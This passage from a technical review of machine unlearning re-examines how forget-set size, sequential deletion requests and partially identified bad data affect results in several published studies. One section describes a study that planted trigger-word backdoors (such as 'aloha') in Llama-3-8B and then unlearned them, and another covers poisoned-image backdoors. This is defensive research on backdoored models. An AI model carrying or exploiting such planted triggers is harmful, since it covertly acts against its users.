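Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, conclude that unlearning gets steadily harder as the forget set grows. They mainly study whether a fact forgotten in one language survives in others, and they run all of those tests at 10% because they consider it the hardest setting. An appendix gives results at all three sizes, apparently for Llama 3 in English. Each cell in the table below lists the values at 1%, 5% and 10%. The table adds the distance each p-value implies,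 assuming 40, 200 and 300 scored questions respectively.

| Method | Model utility | Forget quality | Implied distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.0013 / $2\times10^{-15}$ / $2\times10^{-21}$ | 0.43 / 0.41 / 0.40 |
| Preference optimization | 0.62 / 0.45 / 0.54 | 0.014 / $2\times10^{-10}$ / $1\times10^{-16}$ | 0.35 / 0.34 / 0.35 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.61 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.014 / $1\times10^{-7}$ / $1\times10^{-22}$ | 0.35 / 0.29 / 0.41 |
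| Gradient difference | 0.61 / 0.30 / 0.59 | 0.007 / $3\times10^{-12}$ / $3\times10^{-25}$ | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.43 |
| NPO | 0.46 / 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.79 / 0.63 / 0.03 | 0.15 / 0.08 / 0.12 |
| FLAT | 0.61 / 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.054 / 0.074 / 0.084 | 0.30 / 0.13 / 0.10 |
| UNLEARN | 0.61 / 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.32 / 0.26 | 0.22 / 0.10 / 0.08 |

FLAT adjusts the loss using a measure of divergence between distributions. UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck's own method, looks for the directions in the weights that encode the facts to be forgotten and projects them out.

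Most of the apparent rise in difficulty comes from the sample-size effect. For preference optimization, forget quality falls by 14 orders of magnitude while the distance stays at about 0.35. Forget quality falls even more steeply for the original model, which has forgotten nothing at any size. Two methods don't follow the claimed trend even on the p-value. FLAT's forget quality rises at each step, and UNLEARN's is highest at 5%.

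No method's distance from the retrained model rises steadily as the forget set grows. FLAT and UNLEARN are much closer to the retrained model at 10% than at 1%, partly because noise shrinks as the number of questions grows. At each size, UNLEARN's distance is only slightly above what chance would produce between independent samples, so its results are consistent with no change.

The evidence for a rise between 5% and 10% is better. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO all move further from the reference, even though the noise should shrink. NPO's distance rises from 0.08 to 0.12. The lower figure is close to the 0.06 between two of Maini and colleagues' retrained models. The table has one figure per cell and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

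Utility doesn't fall steadily as the forget set grows either. Preference optimization and gradient difference reduce it most at 5% and much less at 10%. Maini and colleagues saw utility first collapse during training with these two methods, then recover as forget quality fell again. The smaller loss at 10% could be because those runs are longer and stop later in this cycle.

Lizzo and Heck justify testing only at 10% by arguing that conclusions there also hold for smaller forget sets. NPO is a counterexample in their own table, since it passes their threshold of 0.1 at 1% and 5% but fails at 10%. Their cross-lingual results may well change with the size of the forget set, but the experiments don't show whether they do.

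### Vision-language models from 5% to 20%

In an experiment on models that take both images and text, forgetting improved as the forget set grew. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, invented 20 people, each with generated portraits and personal details such as an address, a job and a medical condition. They fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 on 2,560 examples, then applied five unlearning methods to between 5% and 20% of the data.

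They built the dataset because models had barely learned the invented people in earlier benchmarks of this kind, which made those benchmarks poor tests of forgetting. On this dataset, the 7B model reproduced 91.5% of the personal details after fine-tuning, up from 13.3%, and the 13B model reproduced 96.4%, up from 11.3%.

As the forget set grew from 5% to 20%, all five methods removed more of the targeted details and more of the details about other people. The 13B model's results changed less with forget set size, particularly for gradient difference. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a larger model stores information more redundantly, so the updates affect it less.

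The same redundancy would also protect the information meant to be forgotten. At 20%, the two models reproduced the following shares of personal details on questions that name the person.

| Method | Retained people: 7B / 13B (%) | Forgotten people: 7B / 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 56.7 / 68.3 | 27.1 / 40.0 |
| Gradient difference | 74.6 / 78.1 | 28.6 / 40.7 |
| KL minimization | 56.7 / 67.9 | 27.1 / 40.0 |
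| Direct preference optimization | 71.4 / 64.7 | 42.1 / 44.6 |
| NPO | 50.5 / 63.0 | 21.8 / 36.1 |

With every method, the 13B model still reproduced more of the forgotten details, so its flatter curves may largely mean that the updates affected it less. Both models used the same learning rate, and a higher one might have brought the 13B model closer to the 7B model on both measures. The larger size also didn't always preserve knowledge of the retained people, since the 13B model kept less of it than the 7B model under direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer refusals.

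The number of updates is again a likely reason for the trend. Each method made five passes over the forget set in batches of 64, so if the forget fractions apply evenly to the 2,560 examples, the runs had about 10 updates at 5% and 40 at 20%. Four times as many updates would likely remove more of everything. The comparison also lacks a retrained model, so the right target for the forgotten people is unknown. It is probably not zero, because a model fine-tuned on the other people would learn how the answers usually look and might guess some details correctly.

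Kwon and colleagues add a measure called exposure, which ranks the correct detail by probability among all the values in the dataset. A score of 100 means the correct value ranks first, and random ranking would average 50. Exposure rose with the size of the forget set even as the models reproduced fewer details. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the methods hide information without erasing it. But with a 20% forget set, the 7B model scored between 52 and 55 on these questions, which is close to chance, so exposure provides little evidence of hidden knowledge at that size.

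Direct questions can also miss a deleted fact that the model can still infer. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still affirms that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They query the unlearned model about related facts, keep those it affirms with enough confidence, and use a stronger language model to judge whether the deleted fact follows from them. By this test, standard evaluations overestimate how much a model has forgotten. The effect on a forget-set sweep depends on which facts are deleted together. Deleting more facts at random leaves many supporting facts in place, whereas TOFU removes everything about an author at once, which leaves less to infer from.

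## Removing the same amount at once or in successive requests

A company that has to remove half of its training data may get one request for all of it or five requests for 10% each. After the fifth request, the retain set is the same as after the single one. So is the retrained model, up to random variation between runs, because training from scratch doesn't depend on the order in which the data left. An approximate method can still produce a different model, because it starts each request from whatever the previous one left behind:

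$$\theta_k = U(\theta_{k-1},\, F_k,\, R_k)$$

Here $U$ is the unlearning method, $F_k$ is the $k$-th batch to forget, $R_k$ is all the data that remains after the $k$-th removal, and $\theta_0$ is the original model.

Companies can't always combine deletion requests. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. According to the paper, the GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so the company has to finish the first before the second arrives. Researchers also split forget sets into chunks when they already have the full set. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes this practice for language models, where each chunk is accompanied by some retain data.

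### Errors that accumulate and training that corrects them

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that successive requests are harder, because errors too small to matter in one round can add up over several. But each request is smaller, and most methods train on the retain set again for each one.

A toy calculation shows how these effects interact. Suppose that every 10% deletion moves the retrained model one unit further from the original, always in the same direction, and that one round of unlearning halves the distance to the target. A single request for 50% starts five units away and ends 2.5 units away. With five requests, the remaining distance follows

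$$e_k = \tfrac12\,(e_{k-1} + 1)$$

which gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97. The errors do accumulate, but they level off below one unit, and the model ends up much closer than after the single request. But it also had five rounds of unlearning. If the single request gets five rounds as well, its distance falls to $5/2^5 \approx 0.16$, and now the single request wins. The ranking depends entirely on the training budget.

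Gradient ascent is an exception to this pattern because it has no step that corrects earlier damage. With a fixed number of passes over the forget set, it also makes about the same number of updates whether the data is removed at once or in successive requests.

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of how errors build up in simpler models, specifically regularized convex ones, when examples are deleted one at a time, up to a fixed share of the data. The model is updated with Newton steps, which use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where the minimum is and move there. Close to the minimum, the error after a step is roughly proportional to the square of the distance to the minimum before it, so the method is far more accurate over short distances than long ones.

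One Newton step per deletion is enough if the company keeps the exact model privately and adds random noise only to the copy it publishes. If it may keep only the noisy copy, the next deletion starts from that copy and needs two steps. These guarantees cover each published model separately. To protect the whole series against an attacker who compares the releases, the company needs two steps per deletion in the first case and three in the second. The proofs don't extend to deep networks.

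According to *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026), most certified analyses use the model retrained without all the deleted data as the reference, and so treat successive groups as one large group. The paper argues that this is too conservative when the requests are independent, and proposes treating each later request like the first. The experiments below all use the retrained model as the reference or have no reference.

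### SalUn in five steps

Fan and colleagues removed 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18 five times in a row, using SalUn and fine-tuning. The table compares their results with the appendix results for removing 50% in one step.

| Method | Score (%) | 10% gone | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Forget accuracy | 88.62 | 89.40 | 89.44 | 91.18 | 91.00 | 99.56 |
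| | Retain accuracy | 91.46 | 97.27 | 96.89 | 97.64 | 96.87 | 99.96 |
| | Test accuracy | 86.97 | 87.81 | 85.66 | 85.42 | 84.29 | 94.23 |
| | Membership score | 17.69 | 19.42 | 20.38 | 18.62 | 18.78 | 2.15 |
| | Average gap (points) | 6.70 | 5.11 | 4.98 | 2.88 | 3.04 | 6.79 |
| SalUn | Forget accuracy | 98.18 | 98.04 | 98.38 | 95.22 | 95.58 | 92.25 |
| | Retain accuracy | 99.81 | 99.96 | 99.97 | 99.98 | 100.00 | 94.28 |
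| | Test accuracy | 94.30 | 94.39 | 93.99 | 93.64 | 92.86 | 89.29 |
| | Membership score | 15.00 | 16.53 | 14.82 | 21.98 | 21.64 | 16.99 |
| | Average gap (points) | 1.44 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.65 |

Both methods end up closer to the retrained model after five steps than after one. SalUn's gap is 1.75 instead of 2.65, and fine-tuning's is 3.04 instead of 6.79.

SalUn's average gap is smaller after five steps than after one because its retain accuracy is better. Removing everything in one step damaged the model, leaving retain accuracy 5.72 points below the retrained model's, while after five steps the two match exactly. Forgetting is worse after five steps. Forget accuracy was 0.16 points from the target after one step but is 3.49 points above it after five, which means SalUn forgets too little.

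Fine-tuning's result is harder to interpret because the two experiments evidently used different settings. The first of the five steps is the same task as the ordinary 10% experiment, yet fine-tuning misclassified 11.38% of the forgotten images in that step, compared with 0.63% in the ordinary experiment. Its test accuracy was 86.97%, compared with 94.06%. A higher learning rate would explain this, although Fan and colleagues don't report one for the five-step experiment. SalUn's forget accuracy also differs between its first step and its ordinary run, but only by about a point.

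The comparison of 3.04 with 6.79 therefore mixes the effect of splitting the request with the effect of a much more aggressive setting. Nobody has published a one-step run at 50% with that setting. If its scores were the same as after the first 10%, its average gap would be

$$\frac{|88.62-92.09| + |91.46-100| + |86.97-91.72| + |17.69-19.29|}{4} \approx 4.59$$

This shows that the change of setting alone could account for a good part of the difference, though it isn't a prediction. More than half of fine-tuning's improvement from 6.70 to 3.04 over the five steps could also come from the falling reference.

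Fine-tuning's test accuracy shows little sign of accumulating damage. It is 7.29 points below the retrained model's after the first step and 7.43 points below after the fifth. Forgetting, however, gets worse. The fine-tuned model is 1.65 points more accurate on forgotten images than on test images after the first step and 6.71 points more accurate after the fifth, when the retrained model's difference is only 0.37 points. The fine-tuned model's final forget accuracy of 91.00% looks close to the retrained model's 92.09% because the fine-tuned model has become less accurate overall.

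One possible cause is that, with successive requests, the model keeps training on images it will later have to forget. The last batch stays in the retain set for the first four steps, so at ten passes per step the model trains on it 40 more times before its removal is requested. A single large request involves no such training. The effect would be clearest if forget accuracy is measured only on the latest batch, but Fan and colleagues don't specify whether they measure it on that batch or on all the images removed so far.

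### Four times as much training

If SalUn made its usual ten passes at every step, the five-step run had far more training than the single step.

| Images processed by SalUn | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| With random wrong labels | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| With correct labels, kept to the end | 250,000 | 1,250,000 |
| With correct labels, deleted in a later step | 0 | 500,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |

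Both runs train on wrong labels the same amount, but the five-step run trains on correct labels seven times as much. Wrong labels make up 10% of each batch in its first step and 17% in its last, compared with 50% in the single-step run. These differences are probably enough to explain why retain accuracy recovers fully in the five-step run and why the model forgets less.

Five steps of SalUn would take about 11 minutes if each ran at the speed of the one-step runs. A company that has to answer every request as it arrives would otherwise need five full retrainings, which take 168 minutes according to the paper's timings, so SalUn would be about 16 times faster. If the company can wait and retrain once at the end, retraining takes 24 minutes and SalUn would be only about twice as fast.

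### Larger requests and repeated requests in MUSE

Lee and colleagues built MUSE to test unlearning on news articles and Harry Potter books. It tests scalability (large requests) and sustainability (successive requests) separately. Both tests use BBC news articles and a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B.

The scalability test uses forget sets of four sizes, from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. In the sustainability test, the researchers split the 3.3 million tokens into four separate parts of about 0.8 million and unlearn them one after another. They try gradient ascent and NPO, each on its own and with two kinds of retain-set training, one ordinary and one that keeps predictions close to the original model's. Both tests measure utility, which is how much of the correct answer the model reproduces on questions about retained articles.

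Utility fell as the forget set grew, and it also tended to fall with each successive request. Lee and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot handle large-scale removal or repeated requests.

The same amount of text has been deleted by the last point of each test, so these points could be used to compare one request directly with four. Lee and colleagues discuss the tests separately and don't make this comparison. It would be fairer than the SalUn comparison in one respect, because both approaches use about the same number of updates per pass over the data. With batches of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, a pass over the whole forget set takes about 50 updates, and a pass over each of the four parts takes 12, or about 48 in total.

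The stopping rule could undo that balance. The researchers stop after the first pass in which utility drops below the retrained model's, or after ten passes if it never does. If they applied this rule to every request, a model already below the threshold would get only one pass for each later request. A method that used all ten passes on the first request would then make about 160 updates over the four requests, while a single large request could take up to 500.

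In the main comparison, a single news request reduced the utility of plain gradient ascent and plain NPO from 55.2 to zero, so later requests could not lower it further. The four versions with retain-set training kept between 27.3 and 45.4, and only these can be used to measure how repeated requests degrade a model. Their 95% confidence intervals extend five or six points either way, so a small drop between two requests is weak evidence of further damage.

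Neither test measures forgetting, so the utility score would not show whether a model had recovered its knowledge of the first batch of articles while unlearning the fourth.

### Whether earlier forgetting lasts

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, reran both MUSE tests and added a check on the original forget set. Their interest is in finance, where a language model that already knows which companies did well will look too good when an analyst tests it on past stock prices. Training a new model only on older data would avoid this but costs too much.

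Their method leaves the large model's weights alone. They train one small model on the data to forget and another on data to retain, then adjust the large model's score for each possible next token:

$$\hat{\ell} = \ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{retain}} - \ell_{\text{forget}})$$

Merchant and Levy's method makes tokens that a small forget model favours less likely. With successive requests, new training could overwrite what the forget model learned from earlier ones, allowing the large model's old knowledge to reappear. To check for this, they combined utility on the retain set and performance on the original forget set into one distance from the retrained model. They report strong results on both tests and say that their method preserves utility better than earlier methods as requests accumulate.

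Merchant and Levy (2026) weaken that claim in their follow-up, *Divergence Decoding*, which repeated the tests but measured each method's distance from its own baseline performance. All the methods except gradient difference were within the margin of error of each other. Merchant and Levy still cite the same results as evidence that many requests are a challenge for traditional methods.

The two studies measure different things, which may be why this result seems to contradict the decline that Lee and colleagues found. A method that ruins the model on the first request and leaves it ruined stays very close to its own baseline, so it would appear perfectly stable. A combined distance also can't show whether the model has lost utility or forgotten knowledge has returned. Reporting the two scores it combines separately, alongside the retrained model's, would solve both problems.

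A clearer measure comes from work on image generators. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) scores every deleted image immediately after its own request and again after the last one. An image counts as forgotten if its similarity to the model's attempt at recovering it is below 0.7. The reappearance rate is then

$$\frac{\text{images forgotten at first but recoverable at the end}}{\text{images forgotten at first}}$$

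Images that later reappeared were already easier to recover right after their own deletion. This suggests that they were never fully forgotten and that later requests exposed what remained.

Damage doesn't always accumulate over successive requests, at least over a few rounds. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* removed TOFU's 400 forget-set questions in five rounds of 80. The unlearned model's answers on the forget set stayed close to the retrained model's throughout, although the paper describes its performance on retained data only as "decent".

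### A comparison on equal terms

A fair test would start both routes from the same original models and remove the same five random batches, so that the final retain set and the retrained reference are the same for both. It would also repeat the successive requests in several orders, because the batch removed last gets the most extra training.

The single request and the successive requests should also involve the same amount of training. For SalUn, the single request would get its usual ten passes over the relabelled images and 70 passes over the retain set, for a total of 2 million images, counting repeats, the same as in the five-step run. A second version with 50 passes over the retain set would match only the training on images that are never deleted. Running both would show whether training on images that are about to be deleted does any harm.

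Tuning is harder to equalize between the two routes. An experimenter can retune a method before each of the five requests, so the successive route gets five searches and the single request gets one. A company doesn't know what later requests will contain, so a more realistic design would choose the settings on the first 10% and keep them. The single request would then need its own search with the same number of trial runs, and the published results should also include the single request's outcome with the settings chosen on the first 10%.

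Finally, the experimenter should measure accuracy on each deleted batch right after its deletion and again after every later step. Five batches give 15 forget accuracies, each of which can be compared with a retrained model's. An average over all 25,000 deleted images could hide that accuracy on the first batch has started to rise again.

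## When the forget set is only a sample of what should be forgotten

Papers use "forget-set size" for two different quantities. The sweeps described so far vary how many examples must be forgotten, and they give all of them to the unlearning method. Other experiments fix what must be forgotten and vary how many of those examples the method gets. For instance, if an attacker has planted 799 bad examples in a training set and the developer has found 40, the developer still wants to remove the influence of all 799.

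$T$ is the data whose influence should be removed, and $S$ is the set of examples given to the unlearning method. In an ordinary deletion request, $S = T$, so the two grow together. When $T$ is fixed, a larger $S$ gives the method more information about what to remove and forgetting usually improves, so the curve of forgetting against the size of $S$ can slope in the opposite direction from the curve for ordinary deletion. The right reference, a model trained without $T$, is also the same for every size of $S$, so none of the trend can come from a change in the reference.

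### Ten to eighty examples of a backdoor

In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) planted a backdoor in the language model Llama-3-8B. They trained it on about 8,000 instructions with answers, after inserting triggers such as "aloha" into 799 of the instructions and replacing those answers with off-topic science fiction. The poisoned model produced science fiction for 84.4% of new instructions containing the same triggers and 46.2% of those containing trigger variants it had not trained on. A model trained only on the clean pairs did so for 5.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

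The researchers gave three methods 10, 20, 40 or 80 of the poisoned examples, always with 120 clean ones. All three methods combine gradient ascent on the poisoned examples with ordinary training on the clean ones. The plain version weights the examples equally, and LoReUn weights the poisoned ones by their loss. RapidUn weights each example using estimates of how strongly it influences the other poisoned and clean examples. The table shows means and standard deviations over three seeds.

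| Method | Score | 10 examples | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Attack success, known triggers (%) | 39 ± 6 | 31 ± 4 | 25 ± 3 | 19 ± 2 |
| | Attack success, new variants (%) | 20 ± 4 | 18 ± 3 | 13 ± 2 | 10 ± 2 |
| | Perplexity on clean answers | 45.3 | 45.3 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| LoReUn | Attack success, known triggers (%) | 31 ± 8 | 26 ± 4 | 21 ± 2 | 17 ± 2 |
| | Attack success, new variants (%) | 19 ± 4 | 16 ± 3 | 12 ± 2 | 9.5 ± 1.5 |
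| | Perplexity on clean answers | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.1 |
| RapidUn | Attack success, known triggers (%) | 24 ± 4 | 19 ± 2 | 15 ± 1 | 13 ± 1 |
| | Attack success, new variants (%) | 15 ± 3 | 12 ± 2 | 9.7 ± 2 | 7.8 ± 1.5 |
| | Perplexity on clean answers | 45.0 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 |

With ten examples, about 1.3% of the poisoned data, RapidUn reduced attack success from 84% to 24%. Using 80 examples increased forgetting further without raising perplexity. All the perplexities are below the poisoned model's 50.5 but far above the retrained model's 30.6.

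Each doubling of the supplied examples cut attack success with known triggers by about a fifth. If that trend continued, supplying all 799 would leave attack success at roughly 9% for gradient ascent and roughly 7% for RapidUn, both still above retraining, but these estimates extrapolate far beyond just four data points.

Zhao, Lin and Zhao conclude that RapidUn's advantage is largest when there are the fewest examples. This is true in percentage points against gradient ascent, whose attack success is 15 points higher than RapidUn's at 10 examples and 6 points higher at 80. The relative advantage hardly changes, since RapidUn's attack success is between 60% and 68% of gradient ascent's at every size. At 10 examples, LoReUn's result varied so much between seeds that three runs are too few to reliably distinguish it from RapidUn's.

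The amount of training probably explains little of the downward slope. The methods make two passes over the combined data, drawing three clean examples for every poisoned one. If a pass draws as many examples as the two sets contain, each method takes about 65 ascent steps with 10 poisoned examples and 100 with 80. The number of steps rises by about half while the number of distinct poisoned examples rises eightfold, so the variety of examples likely matters more.

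A small sample can work here because all 799 examples train the same behaviour. A few are enough to correct it, and the correction extends to triggers outside the sample. In TOFU, by contrast, forgetting one author's birthplace does not remove another's. Suppressing the backdoor also doesn't delete the other examples in any sense that matters for privacy, and the researchers caution that their results don't establish deletion.

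### Thirty articles instead of 600

A similar result holds for some standard benchmarks. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a benchmark's forget set a method needs. A coreset is a small subset that can stand in for the whole. Their main tests use WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity with four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so accuracy near that level after unlearning counts as success.

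They applied two methods, NPO and RMU, to Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random direction while holding them steady on other text. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions, with standard deviations over five random subsets.

| Method and topic | No unlearning | All 600 articles | 60 articles (10%) | 30 articles (5%) |
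|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 64.7 | 30.5 | 27.6 ± 1.3 | 28.0 ± 1.8 |
| NPO, biology | 64.7 | 25.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 | 27.5 ± 1.2 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 44.5 | 26.4 | 26.0 ± 0.7 | 26.7 ± 0.8 |
| NPO, cybersecurity | 44.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 ± 2.7 | 32.8 ± 4.2 |

Unlearning 30 random articles worked about as well as unlearning all 600. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, stayed within two points of the result for the full set. Choosing the articles in more elaborate ways, such as by how well the model had memorized them, brought little or no improvement over choosing at random. With RMU, even six articles gave results close to those for the full set.

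The smaller sets need many more passes, however. RMU made one pass over the full set, 10 over the 10% subset, 20 over the 5% subset and 100 over the 1% subset:

$$600\times 1 \;=\; 60\times 10 \;=\; 30\times 20 \;=\; 6\times 100$$

Every run therefore processed 600 articles, counting repeats. With a single pass, the small subsets did much worse, and an experimenter who had fixed the number of passes could have mistaken the effect of too little training for the effect of too little data. The TOFU runs also fix the number of passes.

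The "full" set is itself a sample. WMDP's source collection has about 25,000 articles, and the standard procedure uses only the first 600 on each topic. The aim is to remove knowledge that appears in many articles, and no model retrained without that knowledge is available for comparison.

Shared vocabulary may explain much of the effect. Pal and colleagues used another language model to extract the technical terms from each subset. Running RMU on those terms alone for 300 passes reproduced most of the forgetting. When the researchers gave the unlearned models passages from the forget set to continue, they produced gibberish. RMU may therefore be training the model to malfunction when its input contains biological terms, and a few articles contain enough of those terms to do this. The researchers suspect that the effect would be smaller if the examples in a forget set had less in common.

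Unlearning from a subset can also be easier to undo. Fine-tuning on 600 examples of unrelated material, such as school mathematics, brought back some of the hazardous knowledge, in some cases faster and more fully in the models that had unlearned from a subset. Adversarial prompts recovered about as much from either kind of model.

The results on MUSE, where the model must forget specific texts, are more mixed. The clearest case is NPO on news articles. A model retrained without the articles scores 20.8 for reproducing them word for word. Unlearning on a random 10% gives 20.5, while unlearning on the full set overshoots to zero. MUSE also has a privacy score based on membership inference, which is zero when the model leaks as much as the retrained one and negative when the articles still look like training data. The original model scores −98.7 and the model unlearned on 10% scores −99.6.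 Unlearning on 10% therefore reduces word-for-word reproduction, but an attacker can still recognize the articles as training data as easily as before.

The smaller subset only partly explains that score. NPO made five passes over the 10% subset and ten over the full set, so it processed a twentieth as much text to forget. Still, the membership result matters most to anyone whose article was in the 90% left out of the subset.

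The choice of subset matters a lot in some of these tests. With RMU on the news articles, the score on questions about forgotten articles averaged 18.9 over five random 10% subsets, with a standard deviation of 22.0. The retrained model scored 33.3.

### When the rest of the bad data stays in the retain set

In the backdoor experiment, the clean examples used for repair really were clean. A developer who has found only some of the bad data can't count on that. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, study this case. They manipulate a known set of training images, reveal a random share of them to the unlearning method, and leave the rest where they are. The share is

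$$\alpha = \frac{|S|}{|T|}$$

and they raise it from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Success means that the model gives correct answers on the kind of image the manipulation affected.

Retraining without the identified images is no longer a sound reference, because the data it uses are

$$D\setminus S = (D\setminus T)\,\cup\,(T\setminus S)$$

The second part is the manipulated data that nobody has found. The retrained model learns from it just as the original model did. An approximate method could therefore match the retrained model with an average gap of zero and still have the defect it was meant to remove. A valid reference is a model retrained without all of $T$. Researchers can train this model because they planted the manipulation, but a developer who doesn't know $T$ cannot.

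In the first manipulation, a backdoor, Goel and colleagues put a small white pattern in the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and labelled them all as the same class. Retraining from scratch without the poisoned images they had identified brought no improvement on test images with the pattern until they had identified more than 80% of the 500. An attack with only 100 poisoned images, the number remaining at 80%, showed similar trends, so those 100 are probably enough to install the backdoor by themselves.

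The second manipulation swaps the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, 5,000 images in all. Retraining improved steadily as the identified share rose. A backdoor works as long as enough examples connect the pattern with the wrong class, whereas each corrected cat or dog image weakens the confusion a little. So even with exact retraining, the effect of identifying more of the bad data depends on the kind of damage.

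Fine-tuning and SCRUB, which both train on the contaminated retain set, also failed against the backdoor when many poisoned images remained. SSD, which only shrinks weights, removed the backdoor even when just 10% of the poisoned images had been identified. However, it lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 test images by an average of 8.9 points, while the other methods changed it by less than a point. SSD did not help against the swapped labels.

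Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to how widely the damage is spread across the network's weights. Under the backdoor, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important for the identified images as for the rest, so SSD could find and shrink them. For the swapped labels, the largest ratio was below 200, which suggests that the confusion is spread over many weights.

SCRUB did well on lymph node scans when few of the mislabelled images had been identified, because the scans have only two possible labels and moving away from the wrong one leads to the correct one. With ten classes, moving away from the wrong label can lead to any of the other nine. Bad Teacher did badly on both manipulations because it pushes predictions on the forget set towards randomness, which might satisfy someone who wants a photograph forgotten but doesn't correct a mistake.

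Tuning is difficult because a developer may not know the correct labels of the bad images. The researchers therefore chose settings using the average of accuracy on validation data and the share of identified bad images whose predicted class had changed. SSD's success against the backdoor was highly sensitive to its settings.

A later method also reports success from a small sample. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, save the gradient of the loss on all the training data when training ends. Subtracting the gradient on the retain set gives the gradient on the forget set:

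$$\nabla L(D_f) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(D_r)$$

Their method, Reload, takes one ascent step with this gradient, resets the weights most closely tied to the forget set and then fine-tunes on the retain set. They report that it can undo corruption when only 10% of the corrupted data is identified. The reset probably causes most of the forgetting. When they removed one digit from an SVHN classifier, the model still recognized the digit after the ascent step but not after the reset.

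*Neural Corrective Machine Unranking* (Hou, Finke and Cosma, 2024) uses "corrective" in a different sense, to mean replacing known documents in a search model's results with substitutes. Its forget sets of 1% to 20% contain everything that should be forgotten, so its curves belong with the ordinary sweeps.

### Removing people whose data may be harmful

A developer may also remove data that was harmless. The engagement study *Not Every Subject Should Stay* has no list of bad data, so it ranks the people in the training set by the model's average loss on their video clips and removes the top one, three or five. High loss may mean wrong labels, but it may also mean that a person is unusual or hard to read. $S$ is therefore a guess that overlaps with $T$, and a larger $S$ includes more harmful data and more useful data.

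Accuracy rose and then slipped back on both datasets. The table gives the percentage of clips classified correctly.

| Dataset | Model | Nobody removed | 1 person | 3 people | 5 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngageNet | Retrained | 68.91 | 69.93 | 70.68 | 70.40 |
| | Unlearned | 68.91 | 69.75 | 70.49 | 70.12 |
| DAiSEE | Retrained | 64.74 | 65.53 | 66.20 | 65.98 |
| | Unlearned | 64.74 | 65.30 | 66.09 | 65.86 |

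The proposed explanation is that the top of the ranking contains a few people whose data harm the model, and that removing people further down discards useful variety. The first claim has better support than the second. EngageNet's accuracies come from 1,071 clips, so the retrained model gains 19 correct clips when three people are removed and 16 when five are. That difference of three clips could easily be chance. DAiSEE shows the same small decline, but one backbone, one way of ranking people and three forget-set sizes are not enough to establish that the gain fades.

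The unlearned model gets close to the retrained one with about a quarter of the computation needed for training. On EngageNet, removing one person's data lets the retrained model classify 11 more clips correctly, and unlearning recovers 9 of that gain. It recovers 17 of 19 for three people and 13 of 16 for five, with the same settings at every size. Removing randomly chosen good data almost always lowers the retrained model's accuracy, so here too, whether accuracy rises or falls as the forget set grows depends on which data are removed.

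### Two ways of choosing 236 examples

Sometimes the supplied set has to be larger than the stated target, because a language model may still infer a deleted fact from related ones, as in the Mount Fuji example. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) selected 100 facts from the Harry Potter books and searched Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model, for chains of other facts from which the model could infer them.

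Unlearning the targets and every supporting fact took 616 examples. To reduce the damage, the researchers used a minimum cut. Of all the sets of facts that would break every chain they found, this is the one in which the model has the lowest total confidence. The cut and the targets together came to 236 examples.

Comparing those 236 examples with the 100 targets alone would mix two effects, because the larger set also brings more training. Wang and colleagues therefore expanded the target-only set to 236 examples and trained on each set for five passes. Their forgetting score measures how far unlearning breaks or weakens the supporting chains, and a score of 1 means every chain is broken. Local consistency is the share of nearby, unrelated facts for which the model's answer stays the same.

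| Method | Forgetting: 100 targets only | Forgetting: target-only set of 236 | Forgetting: minimum cut, 236 | Local consistency: target-only set of 236 | Local consistency: minimum cut, 236 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.799 | 0.871 | 0.926 | 0.857 | 0.745 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.839 | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.863 | 0.781 |
| NPO | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.926 | 0.870 | 0.777 |
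| NPO with retain training | 0.555 | 0.716 | 0.883 | 0.924 | 0.891 |
| SimNPO | 0.806 | 0.869 | 0.905 | 0.817 | 0.780 |

(SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not need the original model as a reference.)

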